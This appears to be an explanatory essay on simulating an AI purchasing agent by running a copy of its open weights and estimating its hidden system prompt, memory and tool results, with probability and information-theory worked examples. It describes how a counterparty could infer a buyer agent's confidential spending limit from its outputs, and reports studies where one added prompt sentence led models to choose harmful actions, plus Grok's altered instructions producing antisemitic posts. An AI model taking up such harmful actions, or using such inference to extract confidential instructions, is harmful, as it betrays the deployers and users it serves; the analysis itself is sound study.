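# Reconstructing an AI agent's hidden context, memory and environment in order to simulate it

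## What determines an AI agent's choice besides its weights

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act over many steps. The model consists of weights, the numbers that training produced, which are the same in every copy. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. They can then predict what an agent will do by putting a second copy in the same situation and observing what it does, which nobody can do with a person.

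Simulating an agent is difficult because it requires recreating the agent's situation. The weights alone don't determine a choice such as whether to buy something. The model computes its choice from the text it receives, and much of that text comes from whoever deployed the agent and from the systems the agent has consulted.

Suppose a company uses an agent built on a publicly available model to buy a machine part. A seller offers the part at $90, and the agent must accept or reject the offer. The seller has downloaded the same weights and wants to know the answer in advance, because it has no reason to prepare a lower price if the agent is sure to accept $90. In this example, the seller is the simulator, the party that runs a copy of an agent to predict its choice.

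### One step of the loop

The software around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, a programming agent from OpenAI whose harness code is public. Little of the description is specific to programming.

The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next step. In Codex, this is an ordered list that starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and a block of instructions. These are followed by a note on file permissions, any further instructions from the user's configuration files, a short description of the local machine, including the current working directory, and finally the user's request. OpenAI's server supplies the system message, so someone who has read all of the published harness code still doesn't have the whole context. For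 the purchasing agent, the list would start with the buyer's standing instructions (the system prompt), which might include a spending limit, and end with the seller's offer.

The model then reads the context as tokens, short chunks of text each represented by a number, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampler, a routine outside the weights, picks one token according to those probabilities. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) treats computing the probabilities and picking a token as separate processes. The separation matters for prediction because the weights and context determine the probabilities, but the pick also depends on chance.

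The model generates either a message or a request to use a tool, one token at a time. The purchasing agent, for example, might request the number of parts the company still has in stock. The harness runs the query, appends the result to the context and calls the model again on the longer text. In Codex, the old context is an exact prefix of the new one, so an early tool result is still in the context when the model decides much later.

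When the text approaches the model's length limit, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with something shorter. Codex substitutes a list that includes an encrypted item. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, continues from a summary plus the five files it opened most recently, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. After compaction, a full record of the conversation no longer matches the context.

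Tool calls also change the agent's environment. If the purchasing agent places an order, the remaining budget falls and the next budget query returns a lower figure. Bolin notes that a programming agent's main output is often the code it has edited on the user's machine rather than its closing message.

An agent may gather some of its context during the run. Anthropic describes agents that hold only file paths, stored queries and links, and load the data behind them when a step needs it. What such an agent reads at step ten therefore depends on what it did at step nine. If a copy looks up a rival's price where the original looked up the stock level, it will reach the $90 question with different text in its context, even though both started with the same weights and context.

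### The choice as a function

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, put the loop into two equations. They define a state that contains the agent's current prompt and the model's parameters. The action is a function of the state and a random term; the next state is a function of the old state, the action and a second random term. That is compact, but it folds everything outside the model into a single update. The seller's problem is easier to see with the update split up:

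*a*ₜ = *f*(*w*, *c*ₜ, *u*ₜ)

(*o*ₜ, *e*ₜ₊₁) = *g*(*e*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *v*ₜ)

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *h*(*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

In the first line, the action *a* at step *t* depends on the weights *w*, the context *c* and the sampler's random draw *u*. In the second line, the environment state *e* includes the files, databases, services and other parties that determine what the tools return. This state, the action and any randomness *v* in the environment together produce a tool result *o* and a new environment state. In the third line, the harness builds the next context from the old one, the action and the result.

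*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the random draw explicit. Its sampler adds an independent random number to the model's score for each token and takes the token with the highest total. Once the random numbers are fixed, the scores determine the token. Beckers objects that this is a modelling choice and that working systems need not sample this way. The objection is fair, but the action depends on the weights, context and random draw under any sampler.

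The seller has the agent's weights *w*. It knows its own offer and perhaps the harness code, which are parts of the context *c*. It also knows its stock, its price list and the web page that the agent may visit, which are parts of the environment state *e*. The private inputs are the rest of *c* and *e*, which a simulator cannot see by default.

| Private input | How it enters the decision | Example for the purchasing agent |
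|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness puts it at the start of the context | A spending limit; a rule on when to bargain |
| Tool definitions and other harness text | The harness inserts them before the request | Whether the agent may order without human approval |
| Earlier messages | The harness repeats them at each step | The owner's remark that the part must arrive by Friday |
| Retrieved documents | The harness or the agent loads them during the run | The company's purchasing policy |
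| Persistent memory | The agent reads notes from earlier sessions | A note that this seller delivered late last time |
| Tool outputs | The harness appends them after each call | A rival's quote |
| Environment state | It determines what the tools return | Stock on the shelf; budget left this month |

How much each input matters varies by case. If the system prompt sets a firm limit of $80, an obedient agent rejects the offer and the rival's quote hardly matters. If the limit is $200 and the agent is instructed to take the cheapest offer, its choice depends almost entirely on the quote. The seller doesn't know which case applies, because that also depends on the hidden system prompt.

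Sampling settings are also unknown, though they belong to neither the context nor the environment. The main one is temperature, which controls how often the sampler picks a token other than the most likely one. Beckers points out that different settings give different probabilities and so amount to different models. This means a seller that uses the right weights but the wrong temperature is in effect running a different agent.

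### Newcomb's problem and the copy

Decision theorists have argued for more than fifty years about a case in which one party predicts another's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the chooser to take both. Because the predictor has already filled the boxes, taking both gains an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, therefore recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory treats the act as evidence about the prediction and, with these payoffs, recommends taking only the opaque box if the predictor is right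 more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

The usual statement of Newcomb's problem does not explain how the predictor foresees the choice. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, tries to explain it for human choosers. Neal argues that statistical patterns in how people choose would be enough for moderate accuracy, but that only a simulation of the chooser's thoughts could deliver near-perfect accuracy. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) reaches a similar view and calls the problem "you-complete", meaning that a predictor that can reliably solve it must hold a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of the chooser.

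*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* explains that predicting a person's choice by running a copy of them would require some means of measuring the relevant aspects of the brain and a very powerful computer to run the result. Both are far beyond present ability. An agent built on public weights is easier to copy, because the computer exists and downloading the weights replaces much of the brain measurement. Running a copy is therefore the most concrete version of Newcomb's predictor, since one can say exactly what the predictor does and check whether it would work. The seller is in the predictor's position because it sets its terms before the agent answers, based on the answer it expects.

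Some measuring is still necessary, however. In Neal's scenario, the choosers keep thinking in a separate room after the predictor has filled the boxes, with ample time and paper and pencil, so a simulation of their thinking has to include the room. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent of the room is its context and everything its tools can reach.

### What the simulation premise takes for granted

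Game theorists have studied artificial agents that could predict each other in this way. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) assumes that an agent can simulate what another will do if the other's source code is available. The simulator is a player who decides whether a simulation is worth the resources it uses, whereas the behaviour of Newcomb's predictor is given as part of the puzzle.

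In their leading example, Alice considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings. Bobble may have instructed the system to fake a malfunction and siphon off the money. To win her trust, it shares part of the source code, and Alice can hire a programmer for $7,000 to run the system in a sandbox. She needs to learn which instruction Bobble gave. In an agent built on a language model, that instruction would ordinarily be in the system prompt. Alice could then run the exact weights for a month and still not know, because they would be the same whether or not Bobble was honest.

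The paper acknowledges that it idealises simulation by assuming that it reveals the precise action, works with perfect reliability and "captures all parts of the other agent". It also warns that the other party might provide fake code or change the code after sharing it, and that openness may conflict with privacy and trade secrets. These concerns are greater for a system prompt than for a model, since a deployer can rewrite a prompt in seconds.

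*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a second paper by the same three researchers, states more exactly what a simulation needs. It studies agents that watch simulations of their own interaction before they act, and sets three conditions: the agent can act in the scenario, running a copy of its underlying computation simulates it faithfully, and the agent cannot distinguish a good enough simulation from reality.

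The purchasing agent easily meets the first condition. The second already assumes private inputs, because the computation includes more than the weights. In a footnote, the paper suggests treating a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling parameters, among other things. An agent's output also depends on everything its tools have returned since the start, because those results are in its context when it decides. If the seller runs the right weights on a guessed context, it is running a different computation from the agent's.

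The third condition assumes still more. The paper argues that indistinguishable simulation is possible in principle because an AI agent receives its environment as a stream of bits, and a simulator could supply an identical stream. But to do so, the simulator has to know what the stream would have been. The paper's examples show how quickly this becomes hard. When two small programs each read a list of numbers and output a donation, a trusted third party can simulate them easily. If the agents must instead send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party has to build replicas of the banking systems.

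A simulation can fool an agent and still fail to predict its choice. If a replica bank shows a plausible but wrong balance, the agent might take it for the real bank, yet choose differently than it would have with the correct balance. The third condition requires only that the agent not notice the difference, but prediction also requires that the details affecting the decision be correct.

A simulator can arguably do without most of these details. Kovarik and colleagues make a related point about source code, that a player can keep its bank password private and still show that it has no plans to betray the other player. The seller doesn't need the buyer's login credentials, only the inputs that could change the buyer's answer at a price of $90. This makes the list much shorter, but the seller still has to work out which inputs to keep, and the buyer has most reason to hide its spending limit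 and the rival's quote.

### The exact action and the probability of each action

Predicting an agent can mean predicting its actual move or only the probability of each possible move, and the two require different inputs. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors, using an internal random number generator to choose each move with probability one third. What the paper calls pure-strategy simulation reveals the robot's actual move, so the simulator wins every round. Mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the probabilities, which give the simulator no advantage. The type of simulation also affects which agreements between the players are stable.

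Beckers distinguishes a literal and an idealised reading of a language model, which differ on how the sampler picks each token. On the literal reading, the model runs on a deterministic machine and the sampler uses a pseudo-random number generator, so someone who knew the generator's state as well as the weights, context and settings could in principle work out the exact token. On the idealised reading, the pick is truly random, and nobody can know more beforehand than the probability of each token. Even if the literal reading is correct, the seller can in practice know only these probabilities, because the generator runs on somebody else's computer.

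Often it is enough to know the probabilities of the agent's possible outputs. Many different strings of tokens amount to accepting $90, and the seller does not care which one the agent produces. Pona and colleagues make this a principle of their method, which uses the meaning of an action in its context and ignores the particular tokens. The seller needs the total probability of all the outputs that mean yes. If the agent answers with a single token from a fixed menu, the seller can read that probability off the model. For longer runs, the seller can run the copy many times on the same inputs and count. At temperature zero, where the sampler takes the most likely token, predicting the probabilities is nearly the same as predicting the exact output.

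All of this assumes that the copy has the right context and that its tools return what the real ones would. In that case, variation in the answers across repeated runs comes from the sampler and any remaining randomness in the environment. A seller without the private inputs is also uncertain which context the agent will actually face, and repeated runs on one guessed context will not reveal that uncertainty. For example, a hundred runs on a guessed system prompt may all end in acceptance, while the real agent rejects the offer because it has a limit of $80. The seller's probability of acceptance is therefore a forecast that reflects incomplete knowledge of the inputs.

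## How missing inputs turn a simulation into a forecast

A seller that can't see the buyer's spending limit can still estimate how likely the agent is to accept $90. It works out how the agent would answer under each limit the buyer might have set, then weights those answers by how plausible each limit is. The same procedure works for every other private input.

Let *k* be the inputs that the seller knows, including the weights and its own offer, and let *h* be the private inputs. Given what the seller knows, the probability that the agent takes action *a* is

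P(*a* | *k*) = Σₕ P(*h* | *k*) × P(*a* | *h*, *k*)

The sum covers everything the private inputs might contain. The result is a mixture, which averages the agent's behaviour across several situations, only one of which is real. The seller can estimate P(*a* | *h*, *k*) by running its copy many times on a context that includes *h*. The model's weights don't help it estimate P(*h* | *k*), the probability of each possible set of private inputs, because they are the same for every buyer.

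*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses similar notation for assistants that keep information about their users. The assistant's output depends on the request and on a hidden state that the system assembles for that request, so the same stored information may produce different states for different requests. The seller's sum therefore has to cover what the buyer's harness would load in response to this offer, which may be a small part of what the company has on file.

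If the seller must name one action, it should name the most probable one. *Improved Bounds on Lossless Source Coding and Guessing Moments via Rényi Measures* (2018) gives this as the rule with the lowest probability of error. What the seller knows can vary from deal to deal, so its best achievable accuracy is an average:

best accuracy = E[maxₐ P(*a* | *k*)]

### The purchasing example in numbers

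Suppose the $90 offer could reach a buyer in any of these three situations:

| Case | Probability | Private inputs | Chance that the agent accepts $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Limit of at least $90, no bad memory of the seller | 95% |
| B | 0.3 | Limit below $90 | 10% |
| C | 0.2 | Limit of at least $90, stored memory that the seller once defaulted on an order | 2% |

The numbers are illustrative, but researchers do write such instructions. The buyer's prompt in *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a test environment for negotiating agents, includes a top price marked as confidential. The buyer's prompt in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) includes an order to reject any offer over budget.

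A seller that knows neither the system prompt nor the memory has to average over all three cases:

P(accept) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.475 + 0.030 + 0.004 = 0.509

Even with an exact copy of the model, the seller predicts acceptance and is right only 50.9 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

Now suppose the seller also knows the system prompt, and therefore the limit. If the limit is at least $90, the buyer is in case A or C, and the seller predicts acceptance. The chance that the limit is this high and the buyer accepts is 0.475 + 0.004 = 0.479. If the limit is lower, the seller predicts rejection. The chance that the limit is lower and the buyer rejects is 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.270. The seller's best accuracy is therefore 0.479 + 0.270 = 0.749, or 74.9 per cent.

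If the seller knows the memory as well, it can tell all three cases apart. It predicts acceptance in case A and rejection in the other two:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.475 + 0.270 + 0.196 = 0.941

The remaining 5.9 per cent of errors come from chance in the agent's own answers.

These figures assume that the seller has the right probabilities for the three cases. In practice, nobody can list every possible system prompt, so a seller would draw contexts from its guesses, run the copy on each and count the acceptances. This estimates the mixture with the seller's guesses in place of the true P(*h* | *k*). If an optimistic seller gave the cases probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, its runs would converge on 0.760 + 0.015 + 0.001, or 77.6 per cent acceptance, when the true figure is 50.9 per cent. With a thousand runs, the typical sampling error is only about 1.3 percentage points,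 but the bad guesses would still make the estimate nearly 27 points too high.

Real contexts are better than invented ones, if the simulator can get them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. They wanted to predict how often the new model would misbehave across many users, and a representative sample of conversations suits that purpose. But the seller faces a single buyer, whose context may be unusual.

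### A lower bound on the error

Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the agent's choice remains once the seller has taken account of everything it knows:

H(*a* | *k*) = −E[Σₐ P(*a* | *k*) log₂ P(*a* | *k*)]

Entropy is measured in bits. It is zero for a choice the seller can predict with certainty and one bit for a choice that looks to the seller like a fair coin toss.

Fano's inequality, which the information theorist Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, turns this uncertainty into a minimum error rate. If *ε* is the probability that the seller's prediction is wrong and *M* is the number of possible actions, then

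H(*a* | *k*) ≤ H₂(*ε*) + *ε* log₂(*M* − 1)

where H₂(*ε*) is the entropy of an event with probability *ε*. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it as a pair of questions. Someone who has the prediction and wants the true action can first ask whether the prediction is right, which resolves H₂(*ε*) of uncertainty. If it is wrong, at most *M* − 1 actions remain.

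With only two actions, accept and reject, the last term is zero because log₂ 1 = 0, so the error must be at least the *ε* between 0 and 0.5 at which H₂(*ε*) equals the conditional entropy. With both inputs missing, this entropy is H₂(0.509), just under one bit. With the system prompt known, it is 0.7 × H₂(0.684) + 0.3 × H₂(0.10) = 0.770 bits, where 0.684 is the chance of acceptance given a limit of at least $90. With both inputs known, it is 0.5 × H₂(0.95) + 0.3 × H₂(0.10) + 0.2 × H₂(0.02) = 0.312 bits.

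| What the seller knows | Conditional entropy | Fano's minimum error | Actual minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 1.000 bits | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| System prompt | 0.770 bits | 22.6% | 25.1% |
| System prompt and memory | 0.312 bits | 5.6% | 5.9% |

The bound is slightly too low in the last two rows because it uses only the average uncertainty, and the seller's error differs between cases. But entropy alone can't give a better bound, because Fano's expression is the largest conditional entropy possible for a given error, according to *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018).

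In this example, the bound adds little to the direct calculation. It is more useful when the agent has many options and the simulator has only a rough estimate of the remaining uncertainty. If the agent chooses among 16 suppliers and three bits of uncertainty remain, the simulator will be wrong at least (3 − 1) / log₂ 15, or 51 per cent, of the time, whatever method it uses. More computing power doesn't help, because a prediction made from the known inputs can't contain more information about the choice than those inputs do (the data processing inequality).

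Scarlett and Cevher also show that reliably identifying one of *M* possibilities takes roughly log₂ *M* yes-or-no observations. Identifying the buyer's prompt among 1,024 equally likely ones would therefore take about ten. But even without identifying the prompt, the seller would raise its accuracy from 50.9 to 74.9 per cent with one truthful answer about whether the limit is below $90.

### Which missing inputs matter

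A missing input does no harm if the seller would make the same prediction whatever it contained. This is plausible for decisions that follow strict rules. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories change such decisions and found the models robust to them. A seller predicting a rule-bound agent could probably ignore an emotional story in the agent's context, but would still need to know the rule.

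An input can also be redundant. *ACTOR* (2026) has models play literary characters and removes one part of the context at a time. Removing the character profile or the recent memory lowered accuracy in all three models. Removing the long-term memory changed accuracy by no more than 0.5 percentage points in two models and slightly improved it in the third, perhaps because the memory partly overlapped with the profile. Similarly, a stored note of the buyer's spending limit adds nothing if the seller's system prompt already includes the limit.

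It is harder to know in advance that an unseen input is harmless. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) had agents divide a sum of money under various system prompts. Short, neutral prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" mostly made little difference, but the longer prompt used by DeepSeek made several models much more generous. A simulator that omits the system prompt might therefore lose almost no accuracy or a great deal. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) added a sentence to a model's reasoning before forcing it to choose an action. Even a neutral sentence that named no action changed the model's preferred action in 9.6 per cent of cases.

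At the other extreme, one line in the prompt can reverse a model's choice. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models a record of three harmful actions and asked them to choose the next step from two safe and two harmful options. Under a neutral system prompt, four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose a harmful option in 100 scenarios. When one added sentence told them to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, they did so in 91 to 98 per cent of scenarios. Some smaller models barely changed. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, went from 4 to 7 per cent. The effect also depended on the harmful record, since almost all the models stayed at or below 7 per cent when the same sentence was paired with a safe record.

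A less dramatic change can also make a prediction wrong. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents faced impossible tasks under two prompts that offered the same seven actions, but only one explicitly told them to stop if the tests were logically flawed. The model Fable usually escalated to a human and then stopped when that instruction was missing, but tended to stop directly when it was included.

A simulator with limited time should look first for the input that would add most to its accuracy:

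value of input *i* = best accuracy with *k* and *i* − best accuracy with *k* alone

Knowing the system prompt raises the seller's accuracy by 74.9 − 50.9 = 24.0 percentage points. If no buyer in case B has a record of a default, a seller who knows only the memory predicts rejection when it contains a default, which contributes 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196. Otherwise the seller predicts acceptance, which contributes 0.475 + 0.030 = 0.505. The total is 70.1 per cent, a gain of 19.2 points, so the seller should try to obtain the system prompt first.

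The two values happen to add up to the full gain of 43.2 points, but this isn't generally true. In a simplified version of Rodríguez Salgado's result, a model does harm only when its context contains both the consistency sentence and the harmful record, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. A simulator that isn't told whether either is present predicts safe behaviour and is right 75 per cent of the time. Telling it about only one of them leaves its accuracy at 75 per cent, but telling it about both raises its accuracy to 100 per cent. Ranking the inputs one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that neither is useful.

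Researchers have also developed measures of how much a context changes a model's answers. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines a persuasion score for a single context, which is zero if the context leaves the probabilities of all answers unchanged. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) describes susceptibility as the average effect over many contexts, expressed as the mutual information between context and answer (how much knowing one reduces the entropy of the other). *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a context moves the answers towards a chosen target.

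A seller with the weights could use such measures to screen possible inputs before trying to obtain the real ones. It could vary the rival's quote in the copy's context and see whether the answer changes. But an input that shifts the probability a lot doesn't always make a yes-or-no prediction more accurate. If a note about a late delivery lowers the chance of acceptance from 95 to 60 per cent, the seller should predict acceptance with or without the note. The note would still matter to a seller deciding how much effort to put into preparing a lower price.

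### Ignorance and randomness

More information removes the seller's uncertainty about the inputs, but not the randomness in the agent's answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates this with a fair coin, for which no amount of added context allows a better forecast than 50 per cent heads.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give a standard formula that separates the two. They apply it to uncertainty about a model's parameters. The seller already has the parameters, but the formula works equally well with private inputs as the unknown:

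H(*a* | *k*) = H(*a* | *h*, *k*) + I(*a*; *h* | *k*)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty that would remain if the seller knew every input, and the second is the mutual information between the choice and the private inputs. When the seller knows neither input, the equation gives 1.000 = 0.312 + 0.688 bits, so more than two-thirds of the seller's uncertainty comes from not knowing the inputs. Learning the system prompt reduces that part to 0.458 bits and leaves the 0.312 bits of randomness unchanged.

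Lin and colleagues warn that treating one model as the only possibility sets the mutual information to zero, so missing knowledge looks like noise. A seller that runs its copy only on case A makes the same mistake and measures 0.286 bits of uncertainty when the true figure is close to one bit.

Social scientists have disagreed over what to call errors due to missing inputs. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) investigated why hundreds of researchers had failed to predict teenagers' school grades accurately from 12,942 survey responses per child. They define irreducible error as the variation in outcomes among people whose recorded features are identical. By that definition, when the seller knows neither input, all of its 49.1 per cent error is irreducible, because no method could lower it without those inputs.

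Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that claims about irreducible error depend on the information available. They count error from unmeasured inputs as reducible and reserve "irreducible" for true randomness. By their definition, 43.2 points of the seller's error are reducible and 5.9 are not. They differ from Lundberg and colleagues mostly over terminology, since Lundberg and colleagues accept that measuring new features would lower the error. But Yan and Rahal's definition fits the seller's case better, because somebody has the system prompt and might disclose it.

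Lundberg and colleagues' interviews with 40 families show that an input can also be missing because it was measured too coarsely or because it arose after the measurements ended. A seller, for example, might know that a buyer has a spending limit but not how high it is. One boy's grades collapsed in the term that counted because he was by then attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Similarly, a buyer's budget might change between the seller's simulation and its offer, which would make even a perfect copy of the earlier context out of date.

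The boundary between ignorance and randomness isn't always sharp. *Position* (2025) argues that a strict division doesn't capture how agents interact over many turns. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent can query an unreliable service again or check a second source, which removes some of what first looked like noise. On Beckers' literal reading, even the sampler's draw is predictable in principle.

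### Wrong reconstructions

A seller that doesn't know the private inputs can report the mixture, 50.9 per cent, as its forecast, or choose one reconstruction of the inputs and report what the copy does with it. The second approach can be much worse if the reconstruction is wrong.

Accuracy alone may not show the damage. Suppose one seller always reports 50.9 per cent, while another always assumes case A and reports 95 per cent. Both predict acceptance, so both are right equally often, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, and lower is better. The first seller scores 0.509 × 0.491² + 0.491 × 0.509² = 0.250. The second scores 0.509 × 0.05² + 0.491 × 0.95² = 0.444, which is worse than the 0.250 that a seller who knew nothing about the buyer would score by always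 answering "50 per cent".

A false input can also cancel the benefit of a true one. Suppose the seller has the real system prompt but wrongly believes that the buyer's memory always contains a past default. It will predict rejection every time and be right in 49.1 per cent of cases, compared with 74.9 per cent if it uses the prompt and treats the memory as unknown.

The copy may fill a blank input with an assumption, so leaving it blank doesn't avoid the problem. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shoppers, cites simulations in which changing a product's price changed the model's implicit assumptions about competing products' prices. If the seller omits the rival's quote and tests several prices of its own, the copy may assume a different rival quote for each price. The result isn't an average over the quotes the buyer might really have.

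A simulation can mislead even when the reconstructed prompt has the right meaning. *Read and Ignore* (2026) ran self-directed agents on prompts reworded to keep the same meaning. In one scenario, a Qwen model stated a need for an instruction in 60 per cent of runs with the original prompt, 0 per cent with one rewording and 100 per cent with another. This pilot had only ten runs per wording, and rewording a firm spending limit may well change an agent's behaviour less than rewording an open-ended prompt. But a seller that has correctly inferred what the buyer's prompt means should still run the copy on several wordings and treat the exact wording as one more private input.

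## System prompts: how they steer a choice and how far they can be inferred

In the purchasing example, the system prompt was the most useful private input for the seller to have. A seller that wants to obtain or guess it needs to know what such prompts contain, how strongly they affect choices and what traces they leave in an agent's output.

### What a system prompt contains

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes two system prompts that a research team wrote for the same model to help people reflect on their careers. The first called the agent a "career reflection facilitator" and told it to ask one question at a time, collect at least fifteen responses per session and finish by writing a summary. Participants found the agent repetitive, so the team wrote a second version that called it a "conversation partner", limited its replies to one or two sentences and had participants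 summarise their own themes. Both versions contained fixed wording for particular events, such as a participant mentioning self-harm.

Besides a role and rules of conduct, a company's purchasing agent needs instructions specific to its job. Its system prompt might set a spending limit, name approved suppliers, explain when to use each tool and state which orders require human approval. The harness often adds details such as the date or the user's name when it calls the model. *Benevolent Dictators?* tested the system prompts of four AI products and removed such variables, including the current date, before comparing the prompts.

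Several parties can write parts of an agent's instructions. The company that trained the model may put its own text first, as OpenAI does in Codex, and the business that deploys the agent adds a second layer. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, ranks OpenAI's instructions above a developer's and a developer's above a user's. With an open model, the template that formats the text may also insert a date or a default instruction. So even a seller that obtained the buyer's own instructions could be missing a layer.

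The harness assembles these pieces again for each call, so two calls to the same model can have different system prompts. The date may have changed, the second call may come from another user, or the deployer may have edited the text between calls.

### Experiments that change only the system prompt

In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same questions under an original system prompt, a paraphrase of it and a prompt for a different task in the same field. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus. The researchers used eight sets of 250 questions, and each model answered every question three times under each prompt. They turned the answers into vectors that represent their meaning and measured how similar the vectors were.

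The choice of prompt explained 24.4 per cent of the variation on average, after the researchers excluded one question set with a data error. It explained only 1.7 per cent for MMLU, a test of general knowledge in which many questions have one standard answer, but 42.9 per cent for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

These percentages describe the text of the answers, not the decision. A mathematics problem has the same correct solution under any system prompt, and Chen and colleagues attribute the large effect to different styles of step-by-step reasoning. A prompt can apparently greatly change how an agent writes without changing what it concludes. A new spending limit, by contrast, could make an agent reject a purchase it would otherwise have approved, without changing its style.

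*Benevolent Dictators?* tested a choice closer to a purchase, a dictator game in which each agent had to divide $10. It combined eight models with eight system prompts and collected up to 100 divisions for each combination. The Grok and DeepSeek system prompts made the Gemini, GPT and Llama models noticeably more generous, while Claude's had little effect on any model. The exact size of these shifts is uncertain because the paper shows them only in plots and each model converted its own free-text answers into amounts. Rodríguez Salgado's experiment, in which one added sentence reversed the choices of four leading models, remains the clearest measurement of a large effect.

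*Augur* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, reports a similar swing in a much smaller test of three Qwen3 models on 11 cases with known answers. With the system's usual prompt, the models got between six and eight cases right. With a generic prompt, accuracy fell sharply, and the model fine-tuned for the deployed system dropped from 73 per cent to zero.

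Much of this collapse came from format errors, in which the models proposed actions, such as a rollback, that weren't among the five permitted answers, so it is little evidence about their judgement. But fine-tuning had tied the models' answers closely to one prompt, so a seller that obtains a buyer's fine-tuned weights and runs them with its own prompt may not reproduce the buyer's answers.

Some comparisons between models hold when the system prompt changes. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support users' control over their own decisions, ran nine models on 600 items under four conditions, one of them without a system prompt. The prompt changed the scores, especially on whether an assistant leaves important decisions to the user, but the gap between the leading models and the rest stayed the same. A simulation with the wrong system prompt might therefore show which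 of two models is more deferential, but not how deferential either will be in use.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. It said the change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

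On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Four days later, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. The update had brought back old instructions and was active for 16 hours. xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, which included an instruction not to fear offending people who are politically correct and another to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering.

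Both explanations come from xAI, which gave no figures from its experiments. If they are right, the July case is close to a test of changing the prompt while keeping the weights fixed, and it also shows that a system prompt's effect depends on the rest of the context. xAI said the instruction to match a post's tone led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread, so the same prompt could produce a harmless reply in one thread and an extremist one in another. A simulation of Grok that day using the previous day's prompt would have predicted the wrong behaviour, even with the right model.

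### Inferring a hidden prompt from outputs

A seller that can't see the system prompt may still see some of what the agent produces. If *s* is a possible system prompt and *y* is an observed output, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the prompt after the observation:

P(*s* | *y*) ∝ P(*s*) × P(*y* | *s*)

The weights help with the last term. If the seller knows the rest of the context, it can run its copy of the model on any prompt it can write down and calculate how probable the observed text would have been. P(*s*) is the probability the seller assigned to the prompt *s* before seeing the output.

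Suppose the buyer's agent has already refused $90 once, and its situation hasn't changed. In the earlier example, 49.1 per cent of buyers refuse, and 27.0 percentage points of that come from buyers with a limit below $90. The refusal therefore raises the probability of a low limit from 30 per cent to 0.270 / 0.491, or 55 per cent. A low limit is still uncertain, because a stored memory of a default would also explain the refusal and now has a probability of 40 per cent. The seller would learn nothing about the limit from a question about delivery dates if the agent would ask it under any limit.

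How much a simulator can infer also depends on which outputs it can observe. For each token of the context, every layer of the model computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. The last layer's hidden state for the last token determines the probabilities of the next token. By the data processing inequality, these probabilities can't contain more information about the prompt than the hidden states do, and the sampled text can't contain more than the probabilities.

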